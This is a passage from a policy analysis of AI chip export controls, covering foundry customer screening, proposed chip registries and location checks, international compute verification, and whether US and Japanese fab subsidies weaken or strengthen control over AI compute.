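The foundry rule's legal status was unclear for over a year. In May 2025, BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate worldwide licensing system from the end of the Biden administration. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, wrote to BIS that the announcement had left doubt about whether foundries still had to check designers outside China. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and tightened the foundry checks, so BIS evidently considers the checks in force.

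Designers can now use only the approval route if they or their ultimate parent are in China, Russia, another country of concern or one of the five newly added countries. Other designers keep all three options. ETNews reports that BIS wants to stop Chinese investors from setting up shell companies in Southeast Asia that split an AI chip into pieces below the transistor limit. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gives designers until December 31 to apply for approval.

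The new TSMC and Samsung fabs probably add little risk here, because each company can use the same customer checks at every site. The rule matters less for Kumamoto's first fab because TSMC dropped 12 nm and 16 nm production there, but it covers the planned 3 nm fab.

Rapidus is a harder case because it has never screened customers for volume production, badly needs orders, and wants many small customers with custom designs. A front company would be harder to spot among these than among a few large, well-known customers. But Japanese officials follow Rapidus closely, and a scandal like Sophgo's would do them serious political damage.

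A foundry's willingness to refuse questionable customers also depends on how busy it is. TSMC can easily turn one away during a shortage. If subsidies eventually produce too much capacity, foundries with half-empty fabs will find it harder to do so.

### Records of production and location

Most chip smuggling happens after a legitimate sale, when customer checks at the fab no longer help. Sastry and colleagues therefore discuss an international registry. Each accelerator would get a unique identifier during production, and producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Auditors could then find out who last held a missing chip.

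A fab might try to leave some of its output off the registry. Sastry and colleagues think this unlikely, and suggest that inspectors could catch it by putting instruments on the production line or looking for undeclared purchases of materials. Building a secret leading-edge fab would be even harder. The registry is still a proposal. An additional chipmaker would complicate it less than the thousands of resellers and data centers further down the supply chain.

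Location checks would show whether a chip is still where its owner says it is. In a ping-based system, a server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that no other chip can produce. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer.

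*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, concludes that such a system is feasible at a significant cost. CSET expects the system to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the system's serious shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends physical inspections to follow up the leads.

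Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require exporters to use some method of detecting the diversion of advanced chips, such as pings or inspections. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to questions about his claim.

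Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March 2026 version of the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which need not be random. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can move smuggled chips or bring missing ones back. The bill would also give Commerce up to a year to impose the first requirements. In November, lawmakers were still negotiating over whether to include it in the annual defense bill.

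New fabs change little about location checks, because the chip's designer has to build in the features these checks need, and NVIDIA can do this wherever TSMC makes its chips. But if workers load the secret signing keys at the fab or packaging plant, every new site is another place where someone could steal them.

### Verifying an international limit

No international agreement limits how much computing power countries may use to develop AI. If governments negotiated one, each would want evidence that the others were complying. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where chips are, who uses them and what for. Avellar and Grunewald think regulators could introduce these methods within about a year and that they could also help monitor an international agreement.

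*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares governing AI through compute with nuclear inspections. Nuclear material and advanced chips both have civilian and military uses, require large investments and come from concentrated supply chains. But chips give off no signal like the radiation that border guards can detect from nuclear material, so factory records are especially valuable for chips.

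Counting wafers wouldn't be enough to determine how many accelerators a fab makes, because yield varies so much. With the earlier range of 16 to 27 Blackwell-size packages per wafer, a fab that used 20,000 wafers a month could make 320,000 to 540,000 packages. A company could therefore hide up to 220,000 accelerators a month by understating its yield. The problem is worse at new fabs, because their yields change quickly and inspectors have no history to compare them with.

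Inspectors could narrow their estimate of the number of undeclared accelerators by counting finished packages and stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If each accelerator uses eight stacks, 100,000 undeclared accelerators would need 800,000. Three companies make most of this memory, and the subsidized factories don't add another major producer.

Moving some chip production out of Taiwan could make it easier to cover by treaty. Taiwan isn't a member of the United Nations, and China claims the island, so a treaty covering its fabs would be diplomatically awkward. The problem could be solved, since international nuclear inspectors already work in Taiwan under an agreement that involves the United States. But the United States and Japan could sign a treaty covering their own fabs directly. They would then have to let foreign inspectors near some of the industry's most valuable secrets.

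Production records also couldn't account for the roughly 20 million AI chips that companies had shipped by the end of 2025. An agreement that covered existing data centers would have to rely on inspecting or monitoring those sites, whether their chips came from Phoenix or Tainan.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US licenses for AI chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad | In force since November 2023 |
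| US sales of H200-class chips to China | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Never enforced; formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| US limits on remote access | In force since November 19; existing providers have 90 days to get a license |
| Foundry checks | Issued in January 2025; tightened in November 2026 |
| Chip Security Act | Under negotiation in Congress |
| International chip registry | Proposed |
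| International limit on AI computing power | None |

### Would more producers weaken control?

An additional foundry gives customers another place to try if other foundries refuse them. It also gives regulators another set of records to check and perhaps another government to persuade. Sophgo had few alternatives after TSMC cut it off, but it could have approached another foundry if several had offered similar technology and had spare capacity.

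But TSMC already dominated advanced chipmaking when Huawei obtained its dies, so concentrated production doesn't guarantee control over who gets the chips. Having five foundries, even if only one is careful, may be safer than having a single careless one, but the system would work only if all five were careful.

The subsidies also add more fabs than producers. Even if Rapidus succeeds, the number of leading-edge chipmakers will rise only from three to four. Having more producers probably weakens control, but the fabs in this program would weaken it only slightly.

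China's chipmakers matter much more. SMIC was able to make 7 nm chips in time for a Huawei phone in 2023. The United States has tried to slow its progress by restricting its access to chipmaking equipment. According to Kharon, the American equipment maker Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million, the second-largest penalty in the history of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in a case involving SMIC.

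China's military still buys NVIDIA chips, though it uses a growing share of Huawei processors. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, takes the NVIDIA purchases as evidence that China lacks good domestic alternatives. They also show that some chips get past export controls. If the Chinese chipmaker SMIC catches up with foreign rivals, China will have a supply of AI chips that American licenses and an allied registry can't cover. American and Japanese fab subsidies have little direct influence on whether that happens.

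### Do fabs in allied countries leave control intact?

There is a strong legal case that US export controls apply to chips made by Rapidus in Japan. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule in November 2026, and Rapidus depends on American technology from IBM. The physical bottleneck is even narrower, because every new leading-edge fab needs EUV machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A government that wanted to build a secret or uncooperative fab would first have to obtain those machines.

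Restricting access to EUV machines limits who can build a leading-edge fab, but not who buys its chips. Once ASML has installed a machine in Chitose, it can't ensure that Rapidus sells only to acceptable customers. It could refuse to service the machine, but that would be a drastic response to a single unacceptable sale.

US rules also work better when allies cooperate. BIS gave up on enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from partner countries and the industry. With its own leading-edge fab, Japan would be better able to object to the next such rule, and one stated aim of its subsidies is to make other countries depend on Japan.

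Since July 2023, Japan has also required companies to get METI's permission to export 23 types of advanced chipmaking equipment, with easier terms for 42 friendly countries and regions. The rule doesn't name China, but China isn't among the 42. The rule helps keep Chinese fabs behind because Japanese companies supply important machines.

Chip factories in allied countries leave most of the control over AI compute in place for now, but that control depends on continued agreement among the governments of the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands.

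### Do fabs on American soil give Washington more power?

Chips shipped abroad from Phoenix or Taylor are US exports, so officials can control them without a rule about foreign products. American inspectors can visit the fabs, and courts can order the companies to hand over records. Sastry and colleagues note that the Defense Production Act lets the US government put its own orders ahead of other customers'.

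But Washington already had great power over foundries in other countries. It ended TSMC's standing permission to send American equipment to its factories in China, effective December 31, 2025, so TSMC has to apply for licenses instead, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. action makes it harder for TSMC to ship chipmaking equipment*. The largest accelerator designers are American, which adds to that power.

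The bigger change would be that the United States could put more pressure on Taiwan and TSMC without endangering its own supply. As long as most of its accelerators come from Taiwan, it risks that supply if it pushes too hard. This is unlikely to change before the 2030s, because Phoenix's share is small and it depends on Taiwanese packaging.

### Could subsidies carry AI conditions?

A government that helps pay for a fab could set conditions beyond jobs and production, such as stricter customer screening, auditable records of every wafer and package, or reports of large orders for AI chips. The published terms for TSMC, Samsung and Rapidus don't appear to include any such conditions, but the full contracts are confidential and might include some.

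The American limits on expansion in China already apply beyond the subsidized fabs. A reporting condition could follow that precedent and cover all of TSMC's advanced fabs. If it covered only Phoenix, a customer could avoid it by ordering from Taiwan.

The US government has mostly missed its chance to add conditions to its chip factory subsidies. It has already signed the awards, and TSMC earns so much that it could return its grant if it disliked a new demand. Congress would have to pass a law to attach conditions to the tax credit. Japan has more opportunity, since METI approves Rapidus's research plan every year and hasn't settled the new subsidy for Kumamoto's second fab. But METI worries about putting off Rapidus's foreign customers, which extra reporting requirements might do.

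Fab subsidies are a poor way to require hardware security features, because TSMC can't add a location check that NVIDIA hasn't designed into its chip. Japan's funding for AI chip design would be a better place for that requirement. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes subsidizing the buyers instead, with pilot programs that put chips with built-in governance features into health systems, schools and farm services. Buyers at that scale would have little influence on NVIDIA while it can sell everything it makes, but they could test whether the features work.

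The best argument for conditions on fabs is that they would take little extra work. Foundries already track wafers closely to improve yield, and agreeing on a common format now would make a later registry easier to set up. The argument against them is that a subsidy contract covers only companies that want the money. An export rule covers everyone, and BIS used one to impose its foundry checks without paying any company.

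### Do the subsidies speed up a race?

Sastry and colleagues think government support for chipmaking has probably already accelerated AI by helping companies cut costs, invest in research and expand production. People who believe AI is advancing faster than safety research can reasonably object to spending public money to speed it up further.

These fabs have probably had little effect so far. TSMC would have built much of the same capacity in Taiwan without the subsidies, memory is in short supply, and Rapidus, the clearest addition to world capacity, is more than a year from making AI chips.

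Supporters can also argue that a secure chip supply makes an AI race less dangerous. A government that fears losing access to Taiwan's chips may rush to use them while it can. A larger allied supply could preserve a lead over China and give American developers time for safety work. This would help only if they used the lead to slow down, which neither subsidy program requires.

The subsidies may matter more if governments ever want to limit chip production. Sastry and colleagues warn that a production quota would discourage the investment in fabs that many governments are trying to encourage. Since then, the US government has become a shareholder in Intel and the Japanese government in Rapidus, so both would lose money if a quota left those companies' fabs idle.

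Sastry and colleagues also describe a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy most new AI chips at market prices and release them gradually, so the fabs could keep running and their owners would still get paid. But the reserve would be very expensive, its chips would lose value in storage, and the officials in charge would have enormous power over who could develop AI.
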